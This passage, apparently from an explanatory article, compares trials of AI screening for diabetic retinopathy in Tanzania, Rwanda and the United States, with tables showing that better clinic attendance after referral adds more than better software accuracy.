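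This gain is smaller than the Tanzanian one and much less certain. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points. But everyone in the Rwandan comparison had already had a positive result from the same software, so differences in how many cases each method detected should matter less than in Tanzania, and the gain mostly reflects patients getting their results sooner.

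AOP's *Using AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Rwanda* (2023) reports that the software had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85% for referable DR, measured against human grading. About 64% of participants said they preferred AI to human grading. Patients who have just received an immediate result may prefer the speed rather than the software itself, as the Thai nurses' accounts also suggest.

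The American trial of young people with diabetes, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), measured whether patients completed an eye examination at all, which is an earlier step. Staff either offered patients AI screening on the spot or referred them to an eye care provider. Because the AI test itself counted as the examination and patients were already in the clinic, the design almost guaranteed a completion rate near 100% in the AI group. The researchers include Abràmoff, the founder of IDx.

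| Trial | What the researchers counted | Immediate AI result | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | People with referable disease who reached the eye clinic within eight weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Rwanda | People flagged by the software who attended after referral | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| United States | Young people who completed an eye examination | 100% | 22% |

The American figures can't be compared with the African ones, because completing a test is much easier than travelling to a hospital after a positive result. Chen and Chen cite a 2026 meta-analysis of AI-assisted screening that also found better attendance after referral. The evidence was of low certainty, results varied widely between studies, and much of the effect seemed to come from redesigned care and contact with patients.

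### From a correct grade to preserved sight

The Tanzanian figures show that a better grader alone could add little. Of the 1,000 people screened in the table, 225 have referable disease. The table assumes that the software catches 92% of them and that 39% of those it catches attend.

| Change to the pathway | Cases flagged | Cases that reach the eye clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 81 |
| Software catches every case | 225 | 88 |
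| 60% of flagged patients attend | 207 | 124 |

Seven more people would reach the clinic if the software were perfect, and 43 more if attendance improved. Economic studies have had similar findings. Chen and Chen describe a study in urban China in which AI-assisted screening became more cost-effective when more patients followed the referral advice, and another in which the most accurate model was not the most cost-effective.

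Attending the clinic also does not always lead to treatment. Some patients have a cataract that made their photograph ungradable, and others have exudates near the macula but no swelling that needs treatment yet. Those who need laser treatment or injections have to agree to them and often have to return repeatedly. The hospital in Moshi offers both treatments, but a clinic that sees many patients with false positives has less time to provide them.

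Timely treatment can prevent blindness in 95% of people with sight-threatening retinopathy, according to a review that Cleland and colleagues cite, so better attendance could have a large benefit, but that benefit is hard to measure. If the trial had as many cases as planned, the AI pathway brought roughly 47 more people with referable disease to the clinic than the usual pathway. If half of them needed treatment soon, and treatment saved one in five of those from serious sight loss over the following years, about five people out of nearly 1,200 in the group would benefit, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

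The team acknowledged in advance that the trial was too small to measure effects on treatment or vision, and planned to estimate the long-term benefit and its cost with a mathematical model instead. The estimate will depend on how many patients start and continue treatment, and Chen and Chen find that few studies have followed patients that far. Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has already committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions.
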